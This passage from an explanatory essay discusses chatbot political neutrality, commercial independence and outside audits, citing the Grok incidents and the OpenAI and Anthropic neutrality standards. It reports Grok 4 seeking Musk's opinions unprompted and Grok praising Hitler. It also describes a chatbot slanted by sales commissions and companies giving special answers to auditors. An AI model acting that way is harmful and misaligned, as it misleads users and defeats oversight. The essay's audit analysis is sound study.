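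Publication didn't prevent further problems. In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. xAI apologized and said an update had restored outdated instructions that made Grok echo users' extremist posts. The same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about contested subjects, such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do this in its system prompt. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk thought, and then changed the prompt to discourage this.

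Grok 4's searches show how a chatbot can favor its owner's views without being told to. A published system prompt can reveal an instruction to favor someone, but not a tendency that comes from training. Readers also have to trust that the company is using the prompt it published. Few users will read the prompt, so publishing it helps them mainly if journalists and researchers read it.

### Whether a chatbot can be neutral

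One argument against full neutrality is that someone has to decide which questions deserve balance. The Model Spec tells models to take no stance on euthanasia but to state clearly that slavery is wrong. Most people would agree that slavery is wrong, but that is still a moral judgment. OpenAI also regards refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as "itself a form of agenda" that favors the status quo.

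Standards of balance can also conflict. OpenAI wants its models to give each view attention in proportion to both how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Rent control has far more support among the public than among economists, so a chatbot that gave each side equal space might satisfy many voters but misrepresent the research. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", and that a model is less likely to pass as more dimensions are tested. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't get a perfect score on OpenAI's own test.

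The opposing argument is that a chatbot can be more or less neutral, and that people can agree on some tests of neutrality without agreeing on a definition. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to be able to describe each side's position in terms that side would accept. Stray and colleagues' measure is whether people on opposing sides both approve of an answer, which doesn't require anyone to decide who is right. But both sides can approve of a false answer, so a chatbot also needs a standard of accuracy.

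Full political neutrality is probably impossible, since any choice about what to include will favor some view. Independence from a particular interest is a more modest goal. A chatbot's advice about laptops is independent of commissions if it would stay the same when the commission moved from one laptop to the other. The advice might still be wrong or reflect slanted reviews in the training text, but the commission would not have influenced it. A shopper comparing a chatbot with a salesman most needs to know whether the advice has this kind of independence.

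### What outside audits can establish

An auditor can test for this kind of independence with an experiment. With the retailer's cooperation, the auditor could randomly vary which laptops carry a higher commission and ask the chatbot the same questions each time. If the chatbot recommended laptops more often when they carried the higher commission, the commission would be the likely cause, because random choice would keep the higher commissions from consistently going to better laptops.

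An audit needs many questions to detect a small effect. Suppose a chatbot recommends a laptop 20 percent of the time without a commission and 25 percent with one. The auditor would need about 1,100 independent answers under each arrangement for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An audit with 100 answers each could easily miss it, and the retailer could then advertise that its chatbot had passed.

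Without the retailer's cooperation, an auditor could compare its chatbot with the same model on other websites, or record its answers before and after a sponsorship deal becomes public. Such comparisons are weaker, because the retailer may stock different laptops or the developer may have updated the model in the meantime. They can show that the answers differ, but the auditor would need to see the instructions and contracts to find out why.

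Auditors of political slant must also choose how to define it. In 2025, Americans saw a left-wing slant in Grok's answers, while Grok 4 scored among the most even-handed models on Anthropic's test. These findings needn't conflict, because the first concerned how ordinary answers seemed to people and the second concerned whether the model served both sides equally well. An audit that reports a single neutrality score would hide this difference.

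Results also go out of date quickly, since a company can change a system prompt in minutes. An auditor could repeat the test at unannounced times through ordinary user accounts, so the company can't prepare special answers. The auditor should publish the model version, the website and the interest tested with each result. A certificate that just called a chatbot "unbiased" could make shoppers trust it on questions nobody had checked.
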